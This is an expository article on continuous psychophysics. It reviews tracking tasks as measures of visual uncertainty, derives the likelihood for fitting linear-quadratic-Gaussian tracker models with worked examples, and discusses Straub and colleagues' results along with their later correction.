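Burge and Cormack tested whether tracking could measure differences of a few milliseconds in visual processing. When one eye receives less light than the other, the brain processes that eye's image a few milliseconds later, and a pendulum swinging from side to side seems to swing in an ellipse. This is called the Pulfrich effect. In a forced-choice experiment, they measured the delay by shifting the two eyes' images in time until the illusion vanished. Separately, five people tracked a bar with one eye at a time, and the researchers measured how far the cross-correlogram for a dim bar lagged behind the one for a bright bar. With 75% less light, the delay was between 4 and 10 milliseconds.

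The two methods differed by 0.16 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 milliseconds across comparisons. That is impressive agreement, given that the hand takes about 200 milliseconds to react. It is possible because the measurement is a difference between two stimuli. The same person tracks the same kind of movement in both conditions, so subtracting one from the other cancels the hand's own delay. Measurements of an absolute threshold don't have a second condition to cancel that delay.

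### Animals, children and patients

People and some animals need almost no instruction to follow a target. *Lawful tracking of visual motion in humans, macaques, and marmosets* (Knöll, Pillow and Huk, 2018) used optic flow, the pattern of motion someone sees when moving forward. All three species followed the point from which the flow seemed to spread without substantial training, whereas monkeys need long training before they can report a percept by making an arbitrary choice. Repeating a movie produced very similar eye movements over long stretches, which is good evidence that the stimulus drives the behavior from moment to moment.

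Bonnen and colleagues informally tried a game-like version with children as young as five, who asked for more turns. Bhat, Cicchini and Burr (2018) extended the tracking task from position to the direction of motion, Barnett, Chin and colleagues (2024) used it to study signals from the eye's color receptors, and *Measuring spatial and temporal properties of visual crowding using continuous psychophysics* (2025) applied it to crowding, the difficulty of picking out an object among close neighbors.

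Clinical researchers want short tests that patients can understand. *Eye Movement Evaluation in Multiple Sclerosis and Parkinson's Disease* (2020) recorded patients' gaze for four minutes as they followed a wandering blob, which in half the trials also jumped every two seconds. *Eye-Movement–Based Assessment of the Perceptual Consequences* (2021) used much the same task for glaucoma and other partial losses of the visual field. More recently, *Continuous psychophysics in the clinic* (Pisu, Koselevs and colleagues) describes a pilot with patients with retinal disease. *Study protocol TransTAM* (2024) plans research on emotional disorders that includes five minutes of finger tracking, which it equates with about an hour and a half of forced-choice trials.

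These are also the uses in which motor factors are least likely to cancel out. Parkinson's disease affects movement, so patients may track a blob less accurately than healthy people do even if their vision is no worse. The high correlations reported in 2015 compare different blobs seen by the same person, so they do not show that tracking would rank different people by how well they see.

### The case for keeping trials

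Attention and strategy affect the measurement, as well as motor skill. If a participant's mind wanders for two seconds of a 20-second trial, the cross-correlogram includes those seconds in its average. A participant may also decide that staying near the target is good enough. These problems can be hard to spot. One participant in Burge and Cormack's study reported struggling to track the target in depth, but their cross-correlogram for depth showed little sign of it.

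Falconbridge, Stamps and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments; A new "Bayesian participant" approach*, accept that continuous responses add variability that trial-based methods avoid. They recommend the method instead for mapping how one clearly visible thing affects another, such as how a moving background changes the direction in which a target seems to move. In a 2025 review, Burge and Bonnen are more optimistic, and say that tracking estimates often correlate tightly with forced-choice results or approximately equal them. In the 2015 analysis, the estimates correlated tightly with forced-choice results but did not approximately equal them, as they would need to for a doctor to compare a patient with a norm.

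Researchers have begun to examine the choice of measure and the role of the motor system directly. *Benchmarking performance metrics for continuous psychophysics* (Koselevs, Pisu and colleagues) compares the peak, lag and width as measures of eye and hand tracking. *Continuous psychophysics differentiates visual and motor performance across motor domains* (Pisu, Yildiran and colleagues, 2025) uses tracking to distinguish visual from motor performance.

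Straub and colleagues answer the critics by arguing that forced-choice tasks are not pure measures of perception either. People's answers depend on earlier trials. Showing two stimuli one after the other burdens memory, while showing them side by side burdens attention, and the two versions give different thresholds. This reply is fair for attention and memory but weaker for motor skill, because an unsteady hand rarely presses the wrong button but affects every frame of a tracking task.

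Experimenters also cannot simply measure the hand's contribution separately and subtract it. Rothkopf and Hayhoe argue that in a single trial one can treat perception, decision and movement as a sequence, but that in continuous behavior each action changes what the person believes and does next. If a person's hand slips while tracking, they see a new gap between cursor and target and have to correct it based on another noisy observation.

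## Computing the likelihood when the agent's observations are hidden

To model the eye and the hand together, an analyst needs the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ would have produced the recorded movements. For an LQG agent, the analyst can compute it exactly without seeing the observations the agent acted on. The derivation below follows Straub and colleagues' appendices on their tracking models.

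### The agent's calculation

The world and the agent's observations of it obey two linear equations,

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_{t-1} + V\varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + W\eta_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are fresh draws of standard Gaussian noise. $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ how actions change it. $C$ picks out what the agent can see, and $V$ and $W$ set the size of the noise. The agent chooses its actions to minimize the expected value of

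$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t^\top Q\,x_t + u_t^\top R\,u_t\right).$$

In the tracking models, the state $x_t$ is a pair of numbers, the target's position and the cursor's. $A$ is the identity matrix, since both stay put unless something moves them. $V$ contains the target's step size and the tracker's action variability $\sigma_m$. $W$ contains the perceptual uncertainty $\sigma$ and a second one, $\sigma_p$, for the position of the cursor. The matrix

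$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $x_t^\top Q x_t$ into the squared distance between target and cursor, and $R$ is the effort cost $c$. The action moves only the cursor, so $B$ has a zero for the target and the duration of one frame for the cursor, which makes $u$ a velocity. Straub and colleagues fix this number instead of fitting it because it trades off perfectly with the effort cost. Making $B$ ten times larger has the same effect as making $c$ a hundred times smaller.

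To find the Kalman gain, the agent needs $P$, the covariance of its error just before a new observation arrives:

$$K = PC^\top\left(CPC^\top + WW^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad P = A\,(P - KCP)\,A^\top + VV^\top.$$

To find the control gain, it needs $S$, which measures how much future cost each state will bring:

$$L = \left(B^\top S B + R\right)^{-1}B^\top S A, \qquad S = Q + A^\top S\,(A - BL).$$

The equations for $P$ and $S$ are Riccati equations. Each has its unknown on both sides, so one solves it by starting from a guess and recalculating until the answer stops changing. Both gains vary over time, but Straub and colleagues use the settled values throughout because they found that the gains settle within a few steps, while trials last about a thousand.

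The agent can separate estimation from control because the first pair of equations contains no cost terms and the second pair contains no noise terms.

A one-dimensional case keeps the arithmetic short. Let $x$ be the gap between target and cursor, with

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the noise has variance 1. The agent observes the gap with noise of variance 2. A squared unit of gap costs 1 and a squared unit of movement costs $r = 6$. The first Riccati equation reduces to $P^2 = P + 2$, so $P = 2$ and $K = 2/(2+2) = 1/2$. The second reduces to $S^2 = S + 6$, so $S = 3$ and $L = 3/(3+6) = 1/3$. The agent moves its estimate half of the way toward each new observation and then closes a third of the gap it thinks is there. If moving were free, $L$ would rise to 1 and $K$ would still be 1/2.

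### Why the recorded states are not enough

The experimenter can't see the agent's observations, estimates or exact commands $u_t$. The commands are hidden because action variability also affects where the cursor goes. The experimenter can therefore see only the combined effect of the two gains in the recorded states $x_1, \dots, x_T$. When the target jumps by one unit, the agent in the example raises its estimate by 1/2 on average and then moves by 1/6. An agent with $K = 1/3$ and $L = 1/2$ would make the same first movement.

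The recorded states also lack the Markov property. For someone who knew the agent's command, the current state would be enough to predict the next one. The experimenter has to guess the command from the past. Suppose the gap is now 1. If it was 2 a moment ago, the agent is probably still carrying some of that in its estimate and will make a bigger movement than if the gap had been 0. Every state therefore depends on all the earlier ones, and the likelihood is a product of terms with ever longer histories:

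$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1},\theta).$$

Averaging directly over the agent's possible observations in a 20-second trial would require integrating over at least one variable for each of the 1,200 frames.

Many earlier methods avoided the difficulty by assuming that the analyst had more information. According to the survey in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021), one method for LQG systems needed the agent's Kalman gain and control gain, and others needed its observations or its control signals. An engineer can read the control signals off a robot, but *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) points out that in an animal they are patterns of neural or muscle activity.

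In *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) fit the model without computing a likelihood. They take many recordings of the same movement, compute the mean and covariance of the state at each moment, and search for costs and noise levels that reproduce them. This suits movements that people can repeat, such as reaching for a fixed point. When a target follows a different path on every trial, the average movement provides almost no information. The method also does not use the relation between successive states, which reveals a tracker's sluggishness.

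### Adding the agent's estimate to the state

The way out is to describe the true state and the agent's estimate as one system. Replacing the command with $-L\hat{x}_{t-1}$ in the first equation gives

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} - BL\,\hat{x}_{t-1} + V\varepsilon_t.$$

The Kalman filter updates the estimate by

$$\hat{x}_t = (A-BL)\,\hat{x}_{t-1} + K\big(y_t - C(A-BL)\,\hat{x}_{t-1}\big).$$

Writing $y_t$ as $Cx_t + W\eta_t$, and then $x_t$ in terms of the previous step, removes the observation from this equation too. The two equations then stack into one:

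$$\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\ \hat{x}_t\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}A & -BL\\ KCA & A-BL-KCA\end{pmatrix}}_{F}\begin{pmatrix}x_{t-1}\\ \hat{x}_{t-1}\end{pmatrix} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}V & 0\\ KCV & KW\end{pmatrix}}_{G}\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon_t\\ \eta_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side contains nothing older than the previous step, so the state and the agent's estimate are jointly Markovian even though the state alone is not. The agent's observations appear only as noise in its estimate. Straub and colleagues took the idea from LQG-MP, a robot path-planning method that predicts a robot's future positions and its estimates of them before it has observed anything.

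In the example,

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac13\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \tfrac16\end{pmatrix}, \qquad GG^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \tfrac34\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of $F$ means that the next gap is the current gap minus a third of the agent's estimate of it. The second row means that the next estimate is half the true gap plus a sixth of the old estimate. The noise covariance, $GG^\top$, has off-diagonal entries of 1/2 because the agent partly sees the target's latest step, so the same random step changes both the gap and the estimate.

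### A belief about the agent's belief

An LQG agent's belief is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat{x}_t$. The first Riccati equation determines its covariance, so the experimenter only has to infer the mean. The experimenter represents $\hat{x}_t$ with a second Gaussian, with mean $m_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, which Schultheis and colleagues call a belief about the agent's belief. This second Gaussian contains all the information from the earlier recording that is needed to predict the next state.

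At each time step the experimenter first propagates this belief through the joint system. The previous state is known exactly and the previous estimate only roughly, so the prediction for the new pair $(x_t, \hat{x}_t)$ is Gaussian with

$$\mu = F\begin{pmatrix}x_{t-1}\\ m_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = F\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&\Sigma_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}F^\top + GG^\top.$$

We then marginalize over $\hat{x}_t$, which for a Gaussian means dropping its entries from the mean and covariance. This leaves a prediction for the state alone, with mean $\mu_x$ and covariance $\Lambda_{xx}$. The density of this prediction at the recorded $x_t$ is this time step's term in the likelihood.

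The experimenter then conditions on the recorded state to update the belief about the estimate:

$$m_t = \mu_{\hat{x}} + \Lambda_{\hat{x}x}\Lambda_{xx}^{-1}(x_t - \mu_x), \qquad \Sigma_t = \Lambda_{\hat{x}\hat{x}} - \Lambda_{\hat{x}x}\Lambda_{xx}^{-1}\Lambda_{x\hat{x}}.$$

Each step uses the updated $m_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ from the step before, until the end of the trial, so 1,200 small matrix calculations replace the large integral.

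This procedure is a Kalman filter. The agent runs one to estimate the state from its observations, and the experimenter runs another to estimate the agent's estimate from the state. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly the reverse situation, in which the controller sees the state perfectly and the experimenter sees only a noisy part of it. A Kalman filter gives the exact likelihood in that case too.

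### Two steps by hand

Suppose the gap starts at 0, the agent knows this, and the experimenter then records gaps of 2 and 1.

For the first step, the prediction has mean zero and covariance $GG^\top$. The gap alone has variance 1, so the density at the recorded value of 2 is 0.054, which is low because the target has taken an unusually large step. Conditioning on it gives

$$m_1 = 0 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 1, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12.$$

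The experimenter now thinks the agent estimates the gap to be about 1, because the agent's estimate began at 0 and moved halfway toward an observation centered on 2.

For the second step, the predicted gap is $2 - \tfrac13 \times 1 = 1.67$ and the predicted estimate is $\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac16 \times 1 = 1.17$. The covariance is

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}1.056 & 0.472\\ 0.472 & 0.764\end{pmatrix}.$$

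The variance of the gap is slightly above 1 because the experimenter is unsure what the agent thought, and therefore how far it moved. The density at the recorded gap of 1 is 0.315. The likelihood of both steps is $0.054 \times 0.315 = 0.017$. Software adds the logarithms of these terms, which gives $-4.08$.

The gap shrank more than predicted, and the new belief about the estimate reflects this:

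$$m_2 = 1.17 + \frac{0.472}{1.056}\,(1 - 1.67) = 0.87, \qquad \Sigma_2 = 0.55.$$

The experimenter therefore expects the next gap to be $1 - 0.87/3 = 0.71$. If the first recorded gap had been 0 instead of 2, $m_2$ would be 0.45 and the prediction 0.85, even though the current gap is 1 in both cases. The recorded gaps are therefore not Markov, because the prediction depends on an earlier gap as well as the current one.

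As the recording goes on, $\Sigma_t$ settles at about 0.56, which is a standard deviation of 0.75. The agent's uncertainty about the gap after each observation has a standard deviation of 1. So if $\theta$ is right, the experimenter can estimate the agent's belief more precisely than the agent can estimate the gap.

### Where a false belief enters

So far the agent has had the right model of the task. If it has the wrong one, the analyst needs two sets of matrices. The true ones, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $V$, still move the world and generate the observations. The agent's subjective ones, written with a subscript $s$, go into both Riccati equations and into the agent's predictions. The joint transition matrix becomes

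$$F = \begin{pmatrix}A & -BL\\ KCA & (I-KC_s)(A_s-B_sL) - KCBL\end{pmatrix},$$

while $G$ keeps its form and its true noise matrices. The recursion does not change at all.

Straub and colleagues give a shorter entry in the lower right corner, $A_s - B_sL - KC_sA_s$. It equals the longer form when $C_sB_s = CB$, meaning that the agent is right about how its own actions will change what it sees. This condition holds in their tracking models. Modeling an agent that is wrong about how far a joystick will move it requires the longer form.

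Their most general model, the subjective actor, believes that the target has a velocity:

$$x^{\text{target}}_{t+1} = x^{\text{target}}_t + v_t\,dt + \sigma_s\varepsilon_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \sigma_v\xi_t.$$

Here $dt$ is the duration of a frame, $\sigma_s$ is the step size the agent assumes, and $\sigma_v$ is how much it thinks the velocity changes from frame to frame. The real target's motion has no velocity variable, so the true state has two entries, the agent's estimate has three, and the joint system stacks all five. The agent's beliefs are correct if $\sigma_s$ equals the true step size and both $\sigma_v$ and the agent's initial velocity estimate are zero, so one fit covers both correct and mistaken beliefs.

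In the one-dimensional example, suppose the agent thinks the target's steps have a variance of 1/3 instead of 1. The first Riccati equation then gives $P = 1$ and $K = 1/3$. The control gain stays at 1/3 because the second equation does not depend on the believed size of the noise. A false belief about $A$ would have changed both gains. The table compares this agent with three others on the second recorded gap. The first recorded gap has the same density under all four, because none has yet moved in response to anything.

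| Candidate agent | $K$ | $L$ | Predicted gap | Variance | Density at the recorded gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.06 | 0.315 |
| No effort cost | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.326 |
| Thinks the steps have variance 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 0.293 |
| Blurrier vision (observation variance 6) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.78 | 1.07 | 0.290 |

Like the slow trackers in the opening section, the last two agents have the same predicted average gap and differ only in scatter, with variances of 1.02 and 1.07. Straub and colleagues pointed to this difference when a reviewer asked how the analysis could distinguish such a pair.

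A single step cannot settle which candidate is right, and here it slightly favors the agent with no effort cost. But the densities multiply across steps, so a candidate whose density is on average only 1% higher at each step ends a 1,200-step trial with a likelihood about 150,000 times its rival's.

The same method applies to the original Kalman-filter analysis of tracking. In that model the cursor is the agent's estimate $\hat{x}_t$, so the experimenter records both the estimate and the target and has nothing left to marginalize.

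### From the likelihood to a range of parameters

A single best value of $\theta$ would not show how far the data allow it to vary. Straub and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:T}) \propto p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

to get a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings given the recording. The prior $p(\theta)$ says which values are plausible beforehand. For each parameter they use a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows only positive values, puts half of its probability below a chosen scale and has a long tail above it. The scales are 50 for $\sigma$, 25 for $\sigma_p$, 0.5 for $\sigma_m$ and 1 for the effort cost. To check these choices, they simulated trackers drawn from the priors and confirmed that the cross-correlograms looked reasonable.

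The posterior has no simple formula because the parameters act through the Riccati equations, so the analyst draws many parameter settings from it in proportion to their posterior probability. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) uses the slope of the log posterior to guide its steps, since most random steps through a six-parameter space would be wasted. It treats the current setting like a ball on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower, pushes it in a random direction, and follows its path until it starts to double back. The next sample is a point on that path.

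NUTS needs the slope with respect to every parameter, which requires differentiating through the gain calculations and every step of the recursion. Straub and colleagues wrote the likelihood in jax, a Python library that differentiates programs automatically, so they didn't have to derive the slope by hand. The drawback is computing time. In their larger simulated tests, a data set had 50 trials of 720 steps, so one evaluation of the likelihood took 36,000 updates. They ran four chains of samples on each data set, discarding the first 2,500 samples of each chain and keeping the next 7,500.

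*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026), a conference abstract, objects to the amount of computation this requires and to the assumption that the agent is optimal. It proposes fitting the gains by expectation-maximization, the method that Wu and colleagues used for their forager, without inferring which costs would make them optimal. A fit to several people's tracking data takes less than five minutes on a laptop. The model also allows for noise in the agent's calculations, and even a small amount means that estimation and control can no longer be separated. Without a cost function, however, the analyst learns how strongly someone acts on their estimate but not whether effort is the reason.

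### Comparing models

Adding parameters nearly always improves the fit to data already in hand, so the analyst has to ask how well each model would predict new trials. Straub and colleagues use the widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC. With $M$ posterior samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and $N$ trials, it is

$$\text{WAIC} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(x^{(i)}\mid\theta_m)\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}_m\left[\log p(x^{(i)}\mid\theta_m)\right].$$

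(The published article has a plus sign before the second sum, which must be a misprint, since that sum is a penalty.)

The first sum measures how probable the model makes the recorded trials, averaged over the posterior. The second penalizes flexibility, based on how much each trial's probability varies across plausible parameter settings. A trial whose probability varies widely is helping to determine the parameters, and the model's good fit to it is partly a fit to noise. The analyst can convert the differences between scores into Akaike weights, which sum to one across the models and express their relative support.

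WAIC requires data points that are independent given the parameters. Successive frames remain dependent, which is why the recursion was necessary, so Straub and colleagues use each trial as one data point.

### Fresh noise sixty times a second

The likelihood also assumes that noise is independent from one frame to the next, and scoring whole trials does not remove this assumption. The model draws new visual and motor noise on every frame, 60 times a second, but in a real person, a twitch or a misjudgment may well last for several frames.

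If noise lasts for six frames, six frames with errors in the same direction are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The model treats them as six independent pieces, which makes the posterior too narrow and the score differences between models too large. The reviewers of the tracking paper raised this problem for WAIC specifically. Straub and colleagues agree that the scores may be inflated, but they see no reason for this to systematically favor one model and know of no computationally simple way to avoid the independence assumption within the LQG framework.

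Their defense is plausible for models that differ only in the size of their noise, but less convincing for the subjective actor. Persistent noise pushes the cursor in the same direction for several frames in a row, and so does an agent that believes the target has a velocity. A model with such a belief could therefore fit the data better even if the drifts come from the hand.

The value of $\sigma$ also depends on the frame rate, because $\sigma$ is the noise in a single frame. An agent that gets twice as many independent observations per second can average over twice as many, so an analyst who modeled the same eyesight at 120 frames per second instead of 60 would need a $\sigma$ about 1.4 times as large. The model does not include reaction time, so Straub and colleagues shifted the cursor's path by 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, to remove a constant delay before fitting the mouse-tracking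 data. The delay can instead be modeled by adding the last 12 positions to the state so that the agent sees an old one, but they found that this made no appreciable difference to the fits.

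## Separating perceptual noise, motor noise, effort and mistaken beliefs in tracking

Straub and colleagues used this likelihood to compare four models of a person following a target. Each successive model allows for more reasons why the cursor might be off the target.

| Model | What it adds | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | The cursor marks where the tracker thinks the target is | $\sigma$ |
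| Optimal actor | An unsteady hand and an imperfect view of the cursor | $\sigma$, $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_p$ |
| Bounded actor | A cost of moving | $\sigma$, $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_p$, $c$ |
| Subjective actor | Possibly false beliefs about how the target moves | $\sigma$, $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_p$, $c$, $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_v$ |

The Kalman filter model, used in the 2015 analysis, leaves out hand movement. The optimal actor model includes hand movement with motor noise but no effort, so on every frame the tracker tries to close the whole gap she perceives. Without motor noise, the cursor would always be where she believed the target to be one frame earlier, and the model would be the Kalman filter with a delay of 17 milliseconds. The bounded actor model adds effort, so it is the first in which a tracker who sees the target well may choose to lag. A reviewer objected that nothing in this model is bounded,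 and Straub and colleagues replied that the name refers to Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within limits. In the subjective actor model, the tracker may also misjudge the size of the target's steps or believe in a velocity that the target doesn't have.

The subjective actor includes the other actors as special cases, so an analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand whether effort matters. If it doesn't, the fitted $c$ should be near zero. The same reviewer pointed out that one could also add false beliefs to any of the simpler models. Straub and colleagues decided against this, partly because effort had affected the models' fit the most and beliefs had affected it less.

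### Two trackers with the same lag

Effort and belief are hard to tell apart, and a small worked example (not from the paper) shows why. Suppose a tracker sees her own cursor perfectly, so that the target's position is all she has to estimate. Let $z_t$ be the position of the cursor and $\hat{x}_t$ her estimate of the target. Then

$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - \hat{x}_{t-1}), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + L\,(\hat{x}_t - z_t) + \sigma_m\xi_{t+1},$$

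where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The first equation smooths her observations into an estimate, and the second smooths the estimate into a cursor path. The order of the two stages makes no difference to the result, just as a 10% discount followed by a 20% discount gives the same price as the reverse. Swapping $K$ and $L$ therefore leaves the cursor's response to the target unchanged.

Two trackers can have swapped gains for quite different reasons.

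| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True variance of the target's steps | 1 | 1 |
| Variance the agent believes in | 1 | 1/3 |
| Variance of the observation noise | 2 | 2 |
| Effort cost $r$ | 6 | 2 |
| Kalman gain $K$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Control gain $L$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agent A dislikes moving and correctly understands how the target moves. Agent B minds moving less but mistakenly believes the target is sluggish. The next table shows how both agents respond after the target jumps by one unit and, separately, after the hand slips by one unit while the target stays still. It leaves out all other noise.

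| Steps since the event | A's estimate after the jump | B's estimate after the jump | Cursor after the jump (both) | A's remaining error after the slip | B's remaining error after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

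After the jump, A's estimate of the target's position is always more accurate, but the two cursors follow the same path. Visual noise passes through the same two stages as the target's motion, so it causes the same scatter in both cursors. Motor noise enters only at the second stage. Both agents notice a slip immediately, and A then corrects a third of the remaining error per step while B corrects half.

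If the hand were perfectly steady, an analyst could not tell A from B, however long the recording. Every tracker of this kind with a nonzero effort cost would be indistinguishable from one other tracker in the same way, unless her two gains happened to be equal. Motor noise makes A and B distinguishable, and the more of it there is, the fewer trials the analyst needs. Suppose A is the real tracker and the analyst knows the size of all the noise. If the standard deviation of the motor noise is half that of the target's steps, a single trial of 1,200 frames typically favors A over B by about 14,000 to one. If it is a tenth, the odds after one trial are only about 1.6 to one, and reaching 14,000 to one takes about 20 trials.

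So whether the analyst concludes that someone holds a false belief can depend entirely on how fast small slips die out. This inference is fragile because the model assumes independent motor noise on every frame. If B's twitches last for several frames, her slips will seem to fade slowly, like A's, and the analyst would conclude that she has a correct belief and a strong dislike of moving.

People don't see their cursor perfectly either, which is why the three actor models include $\sigma_p$. *Visual uncertainty about target and cursor in a continuous psychophysics task*, a 2024 conference abstract, tests this parameter by replacing either the target or the cursor with a cloud of dots and varying its spread. A more spread-out target increased both the tracking error and the lag. A more spread-out cursor increased the error by a similar amount but had less effect on the lag. The abstract attributes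 this difference to people controlling the cursor but not the target. People who have just moved their hand know roughly where the cursor should be without looking. This is good evidence that $\sigma$ and $\sigma_p$ describe different things, because the experiment varied one kind of blur at a time.

### Recovering simulated trackers

A reviewer asked Straub and colleagues to say more about which parameters trade off against each other, and they answered mainly with simulations. They drew 200 sets of parameters for the subjective actor from wide ranges (for instance, 0.5 to 100 for $\sigma$ and 0.05 to 2 for the effort cost), simulated tracking with each set, and checked whether the fits recovered the original values.

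With ten trials, or two minutes of tracking, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. They cite simulations of forced-choice experiments in which 800 answers, about 20 minutes of work, gave an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value, and conclude that tracking is at least ten times as efficient. On these numbers the advantage is larger, because the tracking interval is also half as wide. Halving the width of an interval usually takes four times as much data, so the forced-choice experiment would need about 80 minutes to match it.

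However, this comparison of the methods assumes ideal conditions. A simulated tracker never gets distracted, and its visual noise is independent on each of the 7,200 frames, so the interval for a real person is probably wider.

The simulations also confirmed that some parameters still trade off against each other. In one posterior, higher values of $\sigma_m$ went with higher effort costs, but most of the probability for $\sigma_m$ lay between 0.48 and 0.52, so the data allowed only a small trade-off. Straub and colleagues warn against extrapolating such a correlation beyond the region the data support, because the parameters aren't linearly related.

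In a second set of simulations, they fitted all four models to data from bounded and subjective actors with 20 combinations of effort cost and action variability. The Kalman filter and the optimal actor, which have no effort cost, overestimated $\sigma$. The Kalman filter, which also has no action variability, did worse. The other two models' estimates were scattered around the true value, and the model comparison always identified the model that had generated the data.

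This last result came from an easy case. The simulated subjective actors believed that $\sigma_v$ was 10, five times the highest value in the first set of simulations, and that the target's position steps were very small, so they thought the target glided when it actually jittered. A tracker this mistaken should be easy to distinguish from one who understands the target, whereas agents A and B differ much less.

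### Three people and a faint blob

Straub and colleagues then analyzed the 2015 recordings of three people following blobs of six different widths. They fitted a separate $\sigma$ for each person at each width and assumed that the person's other parameters were the same across widths. The subjective actor model therefore had eleven free parameters per person, and the Kalman filter had six.

For both models and all three people, the estimates of $\sigma$ had a correlation above 0.88 with the forced-choice thresholds. Modeling the hand could do little to improve this correlation, since the original Kalman-filter estimates already put the blobs in nearly the right order. The aim was to get the size of $\sigma$ right, and the subjective actor gave lower values than the Kalman filter for every person and all but one of the blob widths.

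The subjective actor also described the behavior better. Straub and colleagues simulated 20 trials with each fitted model and compared the resulting cross-correlograms with the real ones. The correlation was 0.86 for the subjective actor and 0.61 for the Kalman filter. This is strong evidence that the Kalman filter omits something important about how people move. It is much weaker evidence about whether the omitted factor is effort or belief, because agents A and B would produce cross-correlograms of the same shape.

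The model comparison uses the full recordings, so it can in principle separate the two. The subjective actor received an Akaike weight above 0.98 for each person, and the Kalman filter's weight was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Straub and colleagues told a reviewer that the WAIC differences were on the order of 10,000 and should remain significant even if frame-by-frame noise has inflated them. That seems right for the comparison with the Kalman filter, because the odds against it would still be enormous if the true difference were a hundred times smaller. The case for false beliefs is weaker, because adding beliefs improved the fit less than adding effort did.

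The fits suggest that two of the three people believed the target had a velocity, while the third person's $\sigma_v$ was close to zero. The believed size of the position steps was too small for some and too large for others. Such mistaken beliefs would be especially interesting because all three people had written the original study and presumably knew how the target moved. But the apparent belief in velocity could also result from leaving inertia out of the model. The model's cursor stops as soon as the tracker stops commanding it to move, whereas a real arm has mass and can overshoot. A belief in velocity is one of the few ways the model can reproduce this overshoot.

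The three people also differed in how unsteady their hands were and how much they seemed to mind moving. *Study protocol TransTAM* plans to measure such differences in patients with emotional disorders. It cites evidence that people with major depression mind physical effort more and that anxious people's movements vary less. A high fitted effort cost in a depressed patient would be consistent with that evidence, but the patient's lag alone could not establish that the cost was high, as with the slow trackers in the opening section.

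### Off by a factor of two

When the tracking paper appeared in 2022, its most striking result was how closely the new estimates matched the forced-choice ones. The paper incorrectly reported that, for the five easier blobs, the subjective actor's $\sigma$ was on average 1.20 times the forced-choice value and the Kalman filter's was 1.73 times.

To compare the two tasks, Straub and colleagues needed to divide the forced-choice uncertainty by $\sqrt{2}$, because it reflects the noise in two blobs. They also needed to multiply it by $\sqrt{15}$, because people saw each blob for 15 frames and the tracking models work with single frames. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, reported that their code had multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of dividing. All the forced-choice values were therefore twice as large as they should have been, which made the tracking estimates seem closer to the forced-choice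 values than they were.

| Tracking estimate divided by forced-choice value | As published in 2022 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective actor, five easier blobs | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Kalman filter, five easier blobs | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Subjective actor, faintest blob | 2.20 | 4.40 |
| Kalman filter, faintest blob | 2.93 | 5.87 |

Straub and Rothkopf say that the correction does not qualitatively change any of the paper's conclusions. The error did not affect the fits, and the subjective actor still comes closer to the forced-choice values than the Kalman filter does. But the abstract's claim that the method "recovers the perceptual thresholds" no longer holds for human data. In the original numbers, modeling the hand, effort and beliefs reduced the overestimate from 73% to 20%, which could reasonably be called recovery. In the corrected numbers, it reduces the overestimate from 246% to 139%,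 so more than half of the excess remains.

The remaining gap may be larger, because multiplying by $\sqrt{15}$ (about 3.9) assumes that people average perfectly over all 15 frames. Bonnen and colleagues measured thresholds for a single frame that were only about twice as high as those for 15 frames. With a factor of 2 instead of 3.9, the subjective actor's estimates would be about 4.6 times too large and the Kalman filter's about 6.7 times too large.

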